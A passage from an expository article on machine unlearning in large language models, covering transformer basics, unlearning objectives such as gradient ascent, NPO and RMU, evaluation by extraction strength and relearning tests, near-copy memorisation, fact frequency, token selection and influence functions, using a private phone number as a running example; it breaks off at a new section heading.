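# Locating what to unlearn in large language models: training examples, layers, neurons and weights

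## How a language model is trained and what unlearning asks of it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of data, knowledge or ability and keeps the rest. Unlearning is useful because large language models can repeat private details and passages of copyrighted books from their training text, and some hold knowledge that would help a person build a weapon. Privacy law is another reason, since Europe's General Data Protection Regulation obliges companies to delete personal information on request, as *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes.

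The sure way to remove something from a model is to retrain the model without it. But training a large model once can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), so researchers look for cheaper ways to change the finished model. They can start from the training examples that caused the unwanted output or from the parts of the network that produce it.

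### Training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. What it has learned sits in its weights, which are billions of numbers, written together as θ. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really came next get a higher probability. The measure of error is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true continuation y of a text x:

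ℓ(y | x; θ) = −log p(y | x; θ)

Suppose a web page lists a woman's telephone number, 555-0142, and each digit is one token. If the model assigns the true next digit a probability of 0.1, which is no better than a random guess, the loss on that digit is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1.

The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, is a list of slopes, one per weight: each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that weight increases. The training program computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and then moves every weight a short step in the opposite direction:

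θ ← θ − η∇ℓ

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The next batch starts from the new weights. Training on the page with the phone number slightly changes a very large number of weights, and every later batch changes the same weights again, so the page leaves no separate record in the model.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design as a running sum. The model turns each token into a vector of d numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update and adds it to the running total, which is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into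 probabilities. Because the layers work by addition, researchers can split a token's final score into the amounts that individual parts of the model contributed directly. Much of the work on localisation (identifying the components that carry a piece of knowledge or a behaviour) relies on this.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads, and each head calculates which earlier positions in the text matter for the current one and copies information from them. For example, a head might copy the woman's name to the position where the digits begin.

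The feed-forward block, also called the MLP, works on one position at a time. Its first matrix holds a set of key vectors kᵢ. The block multiplies the incoming vector x by each key and puts the result through a simple non-linear function f, which yields an activation mᵢ. A neuron is the unit that produces one such activation. Its second matrix holds one value vector vᵢ for each neuron, and the block's output is the sum of the value vectors, each weighted by its neuron's activation:

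FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Some models add constant bias terms. The number of neurons n is typically four times d, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the keys in a feed-forward block detect patterns in the text, and that the value vectors raise the probability of the tokens likely to follow those patterns. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and found the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one pattern shared by passages for each key, such as a mention of a TV show or a range of times. Value vectors are a natural place to look for stored knowledge, both because of these results and because feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds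 of a transformer's parameters.

In the same experiments, however, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every individual value vector in it. The output combines hundreds of small contributions, so a single fact need not correspond to a single neuron.

### The unlearning objective

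Zhang and colleagues lay out the standard set-up, which splits the training data into a forget set, containing the examples to be unlearned, and a retain set, containing everything else. The same training on the retain set alone would have produced what is called the retrained model. Ideally, the unlearned model behaves just like the retrained model, a goal called retrain equivalence.

For large models this ideal is hard to check, because retraining a model for comparison is too expensive. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, conclude from over 180 papers that the field has to work with a looser goal, which is that the model should stop reproducing the forget set and preserve all other content. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a forget set need not come from the training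 corpus. Developers may instead write new examples that represent a concept. The contents of the forget set depend on whether the target is a document, a fact or an ability.

Most methods then minimise a sum of two terms:

minimise over θ: 𝔼_F[ℓ_f(y | x; θ)] + λ · 𝔼_R[ℓ_r(y | x; θ)]

𝔼_F is an average over prompts x and responses y in the forget set F, and 𝔼_R is the same average over the retain set R. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model moves away from the unwanted response. The retain loss ℓ_r is usually the ordinary prediction loss from training, which rises if the model gets worse at material it should retain. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss.

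The common algorithms differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update, so each step raises the prediction loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon reaches what they call catastrophic collapse, where it loses all general usefulness and writes gibberish.

Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats each forget example as a bad answer and compares its current probability with the probability that the original model gave it. Updates shrink as the probability falls, so they fade out on examples the model has already forgotten. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a variant, SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model and instead adjusts for the length of the response. They did this because NPO removed short answers less well than long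 ones, which matters if the target is a short string such as a phone number.

Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on the hidden state, the vector inside the network at a chosen layer, rather than on the output. It pushes the hidden states for forget examples towards a fixed random direction and keeps those for retain examples near their original values. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method and found that updating only three layers was enough. The paper's first version used a direction computed from pairs of "novice" and "expert" prompts instead of a random one.

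Fan and colleagues compared several of these methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Retraining is practical here because no existing model has been trained on these authors, so researchers can fine-tune one copy on all of them and another on all but the forget set. The benchmark measures forget quality, which is the p-value of a test for a difference between the unlearned and retrained models (1 is best), and general utility, which was 0.62 before unlearning. With 5% of the authors as the forget set, gradient ascent scored almost zero on both. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.79 with a utility of 0.57, and SimNPO reached 0.99 and 0.58. The SimNPO result may not carry over to other settings. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a stark loss of utility with the same method, even with a retain term, and attributes it to the fact that SimNPO does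 not tie the unlearned model to the original.

### Measuring success

An unlearning method should bring the model's score on the forget set close to that of a model retrained without that data, which may be well above zero. On a benchmark of news articles that Fan and colleagues also used, the original model scored 62.9 on questions about the articles in the forget set. The model retrained without those articles still scored 33.3, presumably because it could answer some questions from other texts or by guessing. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 0, further than needed to match the retrained model, and the score on retained material also fell to 0.

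So an evaluation has to track both the loss of the target and the retention of the rest, and it needs a measure that picks up what the weights still hold. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tested candidate measures by attacking unlearned models, for example with manipulative prompts or a little further training, and checking whether scores before the attack predicted scores after it. The most robust was extraction strength. To compute it, the tester gives the model a question plus the first k tokens of the true answer and finds the smallest k from which the model completes the answer exactly. For an answer of T tokens,

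extraction strength = 1 − k/T

If the model needs the first two digits of 555-0142 before it produces the other five, its extraction strength is 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71. The score is 1 if the model produces the whole number from the question alone, and 0 if no partial answer is enough for it to produce the rest.

A single mismatch late in the answer can ruin the extraction strength score, a flaw that *Learning What to Forget* (2026) calls a pathology. A model that recites the first six digits of a seven-digit number correctly but always gets the seventh wrong has an extraction strength of 0, even though anyone who wants the number needs at most ten attempts. Still, *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared measures on more than 450 models and also ranked extraction strength the most reliable overall. Extraction strength depends only on the text a model produces, though, and *Measuring the Depth of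 LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) classes it as an output-level metric.

Even with a good measure, two methods can be hard to rank, because one may forget more while the other retains more. Wang and colleagues address this by blending the weights of the original and unlearned models in varying proportions, which produces a series of models with increasing degrees of forgetting. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses 21 such blends to draw a trade-off curve. One axis is 1 minus the extraction strength on the forget set, and the other is the extraction strength on the retain set. A larger area under the curve means that forgetting causes less loss of what the model should retain.

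How informative the curve is depends on the retain set. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* argues that the usual retain sets are only distantly related to the removed material, so a method can destroy closely related, harmless knowledge without anyone noticing. *The WMDP Benchmark*, for example, prepared specialist retain sets for biology and computer security, but its method worked better with general Wikipedia text because closely related text risked teaching the model the unwanted material again.

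To pass the resurfacing test, an unlearned model must still score low on the removed knowledge after further training on other material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that this material must not contain the target knowledge, so a model retrained without the target knowledge should not recover it. If the unlearned model does recover it, that suggests the knowledge was never removed.

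Current methods do badly here. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied two methods, RMU and LLMU, and recovered almost all the lost performance by training on unrelated data. Deeb and Roger also warn that tests on facts learned in a late round of fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from the original training. This concern applies to TOFU and every benchmark built like it.

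### Two questions of location

Suppose the woman's number appeared on four web pages: her employer's staff page, a tennis club's contact list, an old advertisement for a bicycle, and a directory site that copied the staff page. A model trained on all four outputs the number when a stranger asks for it, and she wants it removed from the model.

One question is which data the model learned the number from. If the developer puts only the staff page in the forget set, even a perfect method may not remove the number, since a model retrained without that page could still learn it from the other three. For the same reason, the influence of each page (how the output would differ had that page alone been left out) may be close to zero. Liu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the Harry Potter novels, where a leaked passage may come from the books or from online discussions of them.

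The other question is which components encode the number. A modest set of value vectors may make the right digits more likely after her name, or the contributions may be spread over many layers, in neurons that also help produce other people's numbers. Localised unlearning depends on the answer because it changes only the chosen components, whereas gradient ascent and NPO can be used without it because by default they can change every weight.

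In the unlearning objective, the first question is what goes into F, and the second is which entries of θ may change. Qiu and colleagues observe that a developer can combine any choice of weights with any training algorithm. Liu and colleagues want data and model components examined together, because they expect that knowing where a model holds something should make it easier to remove what particular data put there.

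## What the target is: documents, facts or abilities

Developers can use the same forget set for different aims. A developer who includes the staff page with the woman's phone number may want to undo that page's effect on the model, stop the model from giving out her number, or stop it from finding anyone's private number. The targets of these aims are, respectively, a document, a fact and an ability, and a method can succeed at one aim and fail at the others.

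Researchers have not agreed on what unlearning should target. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of unlearning for language models. Some methods are designed to remove the influence of particular data, and others to prevent output on particular topics.

### Three definitions

If the target is a list of documents, the aim is to undo their influence on the weights. Let D be the training data, D_f the listed documents, and A the training procedure, which involves some chance, for example in the order of the batches. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define exact unlearning by comparison with retraining. An unlearning procedure U is exact if the weights it produces have the same probability distribution as the weights of the retrained model:

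U(A(D), D_f) ~ A(D without D_f)

Matching the retrained model's answers on a finite list of prompts does not meet this standard. The definition also does not depend on what the documents contain. If the retrained model would still output the phone number, the unlearned model should too.

If the target is a fact, its source doesn't matter. What matters is which prompts the removal has to cover, which Liu and colleagues call the unlearning scope. "What is her phone number?" is in scope, and so is a request for only the last four digits. A question about her employer's switchboard is out of scope. For an answer a and a set S of in-scope prompts, the aim is

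p(a | x; θ_unlearned) ≤ ε for every prompt x in S

while responses to all other prompts stay as they were. A sensible ε is the probability of a lucky guess, which for a seven-digit number is one in ten million. A body of knowledge, such as the plot of a novel, is a large collection of such facts. The difficult part is drawing the boundary of S, because some facts imply others, and Liu and colleagues observe that earlier work often left the boundary vague.

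An ability is good performance on a class of tasks, including tasks not in the training data. Examples are writing malicious code and, in Xu and colleagues' survey, using a particular tool. A model has lost an ability if it does no better on new tasks of that class than a model that never had it. Nobody can test every task, so developers use a proxy. The WMDP benchmark, for instance, uses multiple-choice questions about biology and computer security to measure knowledge useful for an attack without anyone having to attempt one.

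The right target depends on the reason for unlearning. Liu and colleagues connect the influence of data mainly with intellectual property, and abilities with safety. A list of documents is often the wrong way to target an ability. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with both harmful and harmless uses, points out that filtering such a concept out of the training data would remove the harmless uses too. For example, a page on how viruses enter cells may help both a vaccine designer and someone planning an attack. Deleting the page would take the knowledge from both, so a developer who wants to remove only the harmful ability cannot do it by choosing which documents to delete.

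### Near-copies of a deleted document

A developer could find the four web pages with the woman's number by searching for "555-0142". The search would miss a page that prints the number with different spacing or spells it out in words. A model retrained without the four pages could learn the number from that fifth page.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often something like this happens with longer passages. They trained models of four sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. The team deleted these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

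The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word when the filter removed only exact matches of all 50 tokens, about 0.05% of the training data. Stricter filters deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter run of tokens with a memorised passage. The strictest, which required a shared run of only five tokens, deleted about 31% of the training data, and the retrained model could still complete about 1% of the passages.

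Near-copies explain most of this. The team searched the original data for near-copies of some randomly chosen surviving passages and found them for every one. Under the strictest filter, the remaining passages were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage without a near-copy or a pattern to draw on.

The 40% figure probably overstates the problem for a page about one person. Many of the surviving passages that the team printed are boilerplate, such as surname pages from genealogy sites that differ only in the name. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the design with a different model, also found that memorised passages were often software licences and other boilerplate. Unlike most tennis club contact lists, such text exists in many slightly different versions.

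A second experiment shows that models can learn a text from badly damaged copies. The team took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article, and produced up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. They replaced many tokens with random ones in some copies and switched letters between upper and lower case in others. They then fine-tuned existing models on the damaged copies alone. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the texts exactly from copies in which about half the tokens were random. Training on short overlapping pieces of a text worked much less well. Because the team damaged the copies on purpose, the experiment shows what models can reconstruct but does not estimate how often ordinary web pages have this effect.

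Stricter filtering works poorly for a short target like a phone number. The digits 55501 begin a hundred seven-digit numbers, so a filter for five-token runs would delete pages about many other people. It would still miss a page that writes the number in words. Liu and colleagues conclude that even unlearning that perfectly imitates retraining may not stop a model from producing a particular text.

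### Removing more than the documents taught

The best-known early attempt at unlearning in a language model shows the opposite mismatch. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Meta's Llama2-7b forget the Harry Potter novels. They described their aim as imitating a model retrained without the target text, so their stated target was a set of documents.

Eldan and Russinovich needed to estimate what a model that had never seen the Harry Potter books would predict at each point in the text. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions particular to the books and suggest a neutral replacement for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Jon" for "Harry". The original model then predicted the next token at each point in the altered text. They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books, and in the original model's predictions they lowered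 the score of any token that this extra training had made more likely. Finally, they trained the original model to make the corrected predictions when reading the unaltered text.

This took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training. The model's score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.29 to 0.007, and its results on general benchmarks dropped slightly. When asked who Harry Potter is, the new model described him as a British actor, writer and director.

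A model retrained without the novels would be unlikely to give that answer, because its training data would still include reviews, news reports and encyclopedia articles that describe Harry Potter as a fictional wizard. The method had cut the link between the name and magic, which was Eldan and Russinovich's stated goal. They acknowledged that the model might also forget the Wikipedia article about the books, an unwanted side effect that they said further training on the article could repair.

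Whether losing the Wikipedia article is a side effect depends on the target. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, the survey that introduced the idea of unlearning scope, takes the target of Eldan and Russinovich's experiment to be all Harry Potter content, whether the model learned it from the books, blog posts or news articles. Losing the Wikipedia article is then a success, and the failures are the traces that remained, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich played down these traces on the grounds that people can know them without having read the books. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) replied that removing Harry Potter is harder than Eldan and Russinovich had reported.

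The gap is wider still when a fact follows from other facts. Suppose that no page prints the woman's number, but one page lists her in room 12, another lists the extension in room 12 as 0142, and a third states that all the firm's numbers begin with 555. A model that has learned all three facts can work out her number. To remove the number permanently, the developer has to prevent the model from inferring it this way.

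*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats such chains as paths in a graph. The strength of a path is the model's confidence in the least certain fact on it, since one missing fact is enough to break the path. The paper compares three forget sets. The first contains only the target facts, and the second adds every supporting fact that a search can find. The third adds a smaller selection called a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total score whose removal breaks every path. The scores take account of the model's confidence.

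In the example, removing the extension of room 12 would be enough. But the extension is harmless in itself and useful to visitors, and a model retrained without the staff page would still contain it. The developer therefore has to choose between leaving the number deducible and removing something nobody asked to have removed.

### Why developers rarely have a list

A request under Europe's right to erasure concerns the requester's own personal data. A woman making such a request can give her name and say that the model reveals her number, but she can't be expected to know which web pages the developer collected, and those pages may have changed or disappeared since. Xu and colleagues point out more generally that a removal request need not identify any training data, because a fact or an ability may come from records that nobody has identified. A forget set that is easy to assemble may therefore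 leave out some of the relevant records.

Searching the training data is possible for a few models. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, worked with OLMo-7B because its training corpus, Dolma, is public. Dolma contains about three trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as many as the near-copy experiments used. With an index of the corpus, they could count how often two expressions, such as a country and its capital, occur within 200 tokens of each other. This method is quick, but it counts pages that mention both names without stating the fact and misses pages that refer to one of them only by a pronoun or a nickname. Estimating each example's influence is another way to search, but it takes much more computation.

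Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, because the companies keep it private. Researchers then write or generate a forget set. Qiu and colleagues report that the usual way to handle a request about a person or a book is to collect or generate text about it and unlearn that text. Eldan and Russinovich had no access to Llama's training data, so they combined the Harry Potter novels (2.1 million tokens) with a further million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, uses people who very probably appear in the training data and acknowledges that their presence can't be confirmed.

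A forget set of this kind suits a developer who wants the fact gone, but it doesn't identify a D_f to leave out of training, so there is no retrained model for comparison. Benchmarks such as TOFU avoid this problem because their knowledge is added to the model for the test. *PreUnlearn* (2026) contrasts them with benchmarks such as WMDP, which target knowledge already in the pretrained model. *DualOptim+* (2026) describes TOFU as an ideal scenario with full access to the data. A developer who receives an erasure request usually doesn't have that access.

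### Frequency and stage of training

Krishnan and colleagues contrast a request to forget the first author's phone number with a request to forget that Montreal is in Canada. Standard methods treat both the same way, although the model may have seen the phone number only a few times and the fact about Montreal in a great many documents.

To isolate the effect of frequency, they trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with facts such as each person's birthday and employer. One-sixth of the people were in a high-count group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often, in varying words. Another sixth were in a low-count group. After training, the researchers unlearned facts about one group or the other, using only questions and answers. They then tested the model by asking it the questions and by giving it the beginning of a biography to complete.

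With gradient ascent, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups, so testing with questions alone would have missed the difference that appeared in the biographies. In the smallest model, the score for completing the employer's name stayed about 20 points higher for the high-count group than for the low-count group. Larger models answered fewer questions correctly but completed more of the biographies. Training the model to reply "I don't know" barely affected the stored facts, since the score for completing biographies never fell below 98%.

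The same pattern appeared with real facts in OLMo-7B. Krishnan and colleagues made the model unlearn capitals, book authors and other facts from Wikipedia, in groups of 100 whose frequency in Dolma differed by a factor of at least 100. For a similar loss of general usefulness, the model forgot rare facts more thoroughly than common ones. In some cases it stopped giving a common fact as an answer, but its score for judging the same fact true or false stayed at 99% or higher. Common facts also differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. A well-known capital, for example, is tied to many other things the model has learned, so the invented biographies are better evidence that frequency itself matters.

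This is fairly good news for a person who wants a phone number removed, if the number appears in few documents. Each further copy or paraphrase adds to the list of documents and probably makes the fact harder to remove.

When a model learned something also seems to matter. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested models that handle images and text, comparing knowledge from pretraining (real faces and landmarks) with knowledge added by fine-tuning (invented identities and landmarks). For both faces and landmarks, performance on the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much faster during unlearning. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning adds fairly isolated facts, which an unlearning method can remove by reversing the fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining may be more closely connected to other useful knowledge.

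The comparison can't separate the effect of training stage from that of frequency, because a famous face or landmark probably appeared many times during pretraining. Either way, the result fits Deeb and Roger's warning about tests on fine-tuned facts, and most unlearning requests would concern knowledge from pretraining.

### Which tokens matter

Even a well-chosen forget example contains more than the target. In the sentence "You can reach her on 555-0142", only the digits are private, but gradient ascent lowers the probability of every token, including "you can reach her on". Eldan and Russinovich gave a similar example from the Harry Potter novels. If a character says "My name is Harry", training against the last word mostly teaches the model that a name should not follow "my name is".

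Some evidence suggests that unlearning damages models partly because the training penalises all tokens alike. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, removed one word at a time from a prompt and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. In models that had collapsed into nonsense, removing a word no longer made a difference, and this was true of common words too. The researchers attribute the collapse to the uniform penalty. Their observation fits that explanation, but a model that writes nonsense would probably ignore its prompt whatever caused the damage.

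How facts are arranged in the training text also affects how well they can be unlearned. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on passages that each contained several facts, then tried to remove some of those facts. Unlearning worked better on the dataset whose passages divided neatly into self-contained statements.

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, choose the tokens automatically. They hide the nouns in a question and measure how much the probability of each token in the true answer changes:

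Δᵢ = |log p(token i | full question) − log p(token i | question with nouns hidden)|

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. For the question "What is Anna's phone number?" and the answer "It is 555-0142", hiding the nouns should greatly change the probability of the digits but barely change that of "it is". Wu and Zhou rescale this measure and the model's uncertainty at each position to the same range, then combine them with weights of 70% and 30%. They apply the forget loss only to the 20% of tokens in each example with the highest combined scores.

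They tested the selection on TOFU with 10% of its authors as the forget set. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B as extraction strength, which should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Before unlearning, it was 0.81 on the forget set and 0.84 on the retain set.

| Method | Forget set, all tokens | Forget set, top 20% | Retain set, all tokens | Retain set, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
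| Gradient ascent | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RMU | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

All three methods removed more of the target and kept more of the rest. Selecting 10% of tokens left the removal incomplete, and selecting 60% lost much of the advantage. Restricting the loss to fewer tokens also changes the size of each update, as Wu and Zhou acknowledge, so part of the gain may not depend on which tokens they picked. They also argue mathematically that selection reduces noise in the updates, but the argument assumes that the other tokens contribute nothing useful to forgetting, so it can't be evidence for that.

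On WMDP, where the target is an ability, the gains in forgetting were smaller. With NPO on the same family of models, accuracy on the biology questions was 64.1% before unlearning, 34.7% after ordinary unlearning and 32.8% with token selection. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge was 56.9% with token selection, compared with 54.8% after ordinary unlearning and 57.9% originally. Selection probably helps less with forgetting here because a passage on laboratory technique may have no short string that contains the dangerous information, whereas the answer to a question about an author often depends on one name or date.

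Selecting tokens also narrows the target. Retraining a model without a document would remove everything it had learned from every token in that document, including style and incidental details. Training against only a fifth of the tokens targets the fact and leaves the document's other influence largely intact. Wu and Zhou warn that this may also leave traces of the fact, and they did not test whether further training brings the removed knowledge back.

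## The influence of a single training example

A developer can directly measure how much the staff page contributed to the model's knowledge of the woman's phone number by training the model again on everything except that page and comparing the two models. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and the difference between the models is the page's influence.

Let θ* be the weights after training on all N examples, and θ₋z the weights after training on all of them except z. The influence of z on the weights is θ₋z − θ*. Its influence on an output f, such as the log-probability of 555-0142 after the woman's name, is f(θ₋z) − f(θ*).

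A developer who wants to unlearn the staff page as a document has to undo its entire influence on the weights, including everything else the model learned from it, such as the names of other staff. Attribution methods, which trace an output back to training examples, usually measure influence on that one output. A page can change the weights while barely affecting the answer to a particular question, so the staff page may score low for the phone number even if the model learned other things from it.

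### Deriving the influence function

An influence function uses only the finished model to estimate how retraining without a given example would change it, because retraining a large model once for every page in its corpus is infeasible. The technique comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives it as follows.

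Instead of deleting z outright, give it an adjustable extra weight ε in the training loss:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ)

At ε = 0 this is ordinary training. At ε = −1/N the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which has the same effect as leaving z out. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

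H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z; θ*) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in each direction. Solving for the change in the weights gives the influence function:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

Extra weight on z moves the model's weights so that the loss on z falls. The factor H⁻¹ makes the move larger in directions where the overall training loss is nearly flat, and smaller where it curves steeply. To estimate the effect of removing z, multiply by −1/N:

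θ₋z − θ* ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

For an output f, the chain rule adds the gradient of f:

f(θ₋z) − f(θ*) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

Researchers often omit the factor 1/N from influence scores for an output and reverse the sign, so a high score means the example raises f. Since H has a row and column for every weight, they have to approximate it for any large model.

### A worked example

Take a model with a single weight θ, trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the squared loss ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, which is 4. Without the 10 the mean would be 2, so the exact effect of removing 10 is −2.

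For the estimate, the gradient of the loss on 10 is θ − x = 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative of every loss is 1, so H = 1. The formula gives ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5.

The estimate falls short because it replaces a curve with a straight line. The exact solution is θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), whose slope is 6 at ε = 0 and gets steeper as ε falls towards −¼. Extending the initial slope that far takes θ only to 2.5. For a mean of N numbers, the estimated effect is always (N − 1)/N of the true effect, so with a million numbers it would be too small by one part in a million.

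Adding a second copy of 10 raises the mean from 4 to 5.2. The influence function predicts a rise of 1.5, the same size as the fall it predicts for removing the only copy. The two predictions match in size because the influence function is a straight-line approximation, a symmetry that Grosse, Bae and colleagues point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

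With both copies in the data, the mean is 5.2. Removing one copy lowers it to 4, an influence of −1.2, and removing both lowers it to 2, an influence of −3.2. Doubling the influence of one copy gives only −2.4, which underestimates the influence of the pair. The formula underestimates it further, giving −0.96 for each copy and −1.92 for the two together.

The problem is worse for duplicated web text, such as the four pages with the phone number. Once the model gives the true digits a probability close to 1, the gradient of the loss on those digits is close to zero, and the formula can then give every copy a low score. A developer who tests pages one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters. It is safer to find the near-copies first and estimate their influence as a group.

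### Where the premises fail

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single best set of weights, that training reached it, and that removing the example makes only a small change. The first two assumptions hold exactly for the mean, but neither holds for language models.

Many different sets of weights can fit the training data equally well. For example, swapping two neurons in a feed-forward block, along with their key and value vectors, changes the weights but not the outputs. The Hessian may then have no inverse, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is undefined in that case. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save computing or avoid overfitting. The gradient is not zero at that point, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

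The assumption of a small change is reasonable for one page among hundreds of millions, but less so for a forget set with thousands of near-copies. The formula also does not account for the order of the training examples.

In practice, researchers replace H with a related matrix G, called the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights and so never has negative curvature. They add a small constant λ to its diagonal, a step called damping, which guarantees an inverse. With θˢ for the weights at which training stopped, the formula becomes

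dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θˢ)

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated what this formula estimates. They split its disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The formula describes a change that starts from the finished weights, whereas retraining starts from scratch.
- Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
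- Retraining an unfinished model also changes it through the extra training, which has nothing to do with the missing example.
- The formula follows a straight line instead of a curve.
- Software computes the matrix inverse only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement in every neural network they tested, including a small transformer. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a different question. They named that answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of z, it is the θ that minimises

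(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖², with ε = 1/N

Here h(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output on example i. The Bregman divergence Dᵢ measures how far that output has moved from the finished model's output. To compute it, take the loss at the new output and subtract the value that a straight-line extension from the old output would predict:

Dᵢ(h, hˢ) = ℓᵢ(h) − ℓᵢ(hˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(hˢ)ᵀ(h − hˢ)

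For the loss that language models use, this means training the network on its own earlier predictions instead of the true next tokens. The term −ε ℓ(z; θ) raises the loss on z, and the last term penalises distance from the old weights. With no example removed, the trained model is already the best solution to this problem, even if training stopped early.

To test this reading, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen examples from the training data of each of five image classifiers. The correlation between the predicted change in test loss and the change after retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while the correlation with the change under the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Agreement on the ranking of examples, which matters for selecting the top-ranked ones, was weaker for some networks, with a rank correlation as low as 0.52.

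The PBRF has almost the same form as the unlearning objective, with −ε ℓ(z; θ) in place of the forget loss and the other two terms in place of the retain loss. An influence function is therefore closer to a one-step estimate of gradient ascent with a retain term than to an estimate of retraining. Subtracting a page's estimated influence from the weights may well weaken what the model learned from it, but the result is not guaranteed to resemble the retrained model. Grosse and colleagues, who rely on the PBRF, leave open how well it captures training and expect it to miss large reorganisations inside the network.

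In their 2024 survey of unlearning, Liu and colleagues report that influence functions are rarely used for unlearning in language models, because inverting the matrix takes a lot of computation and the approximations reduce accuracy. They think the method has more potential than its rare use suggests, and that restricting it to the weights that matter most for the target could reduce the errors.

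### What high scores pick out

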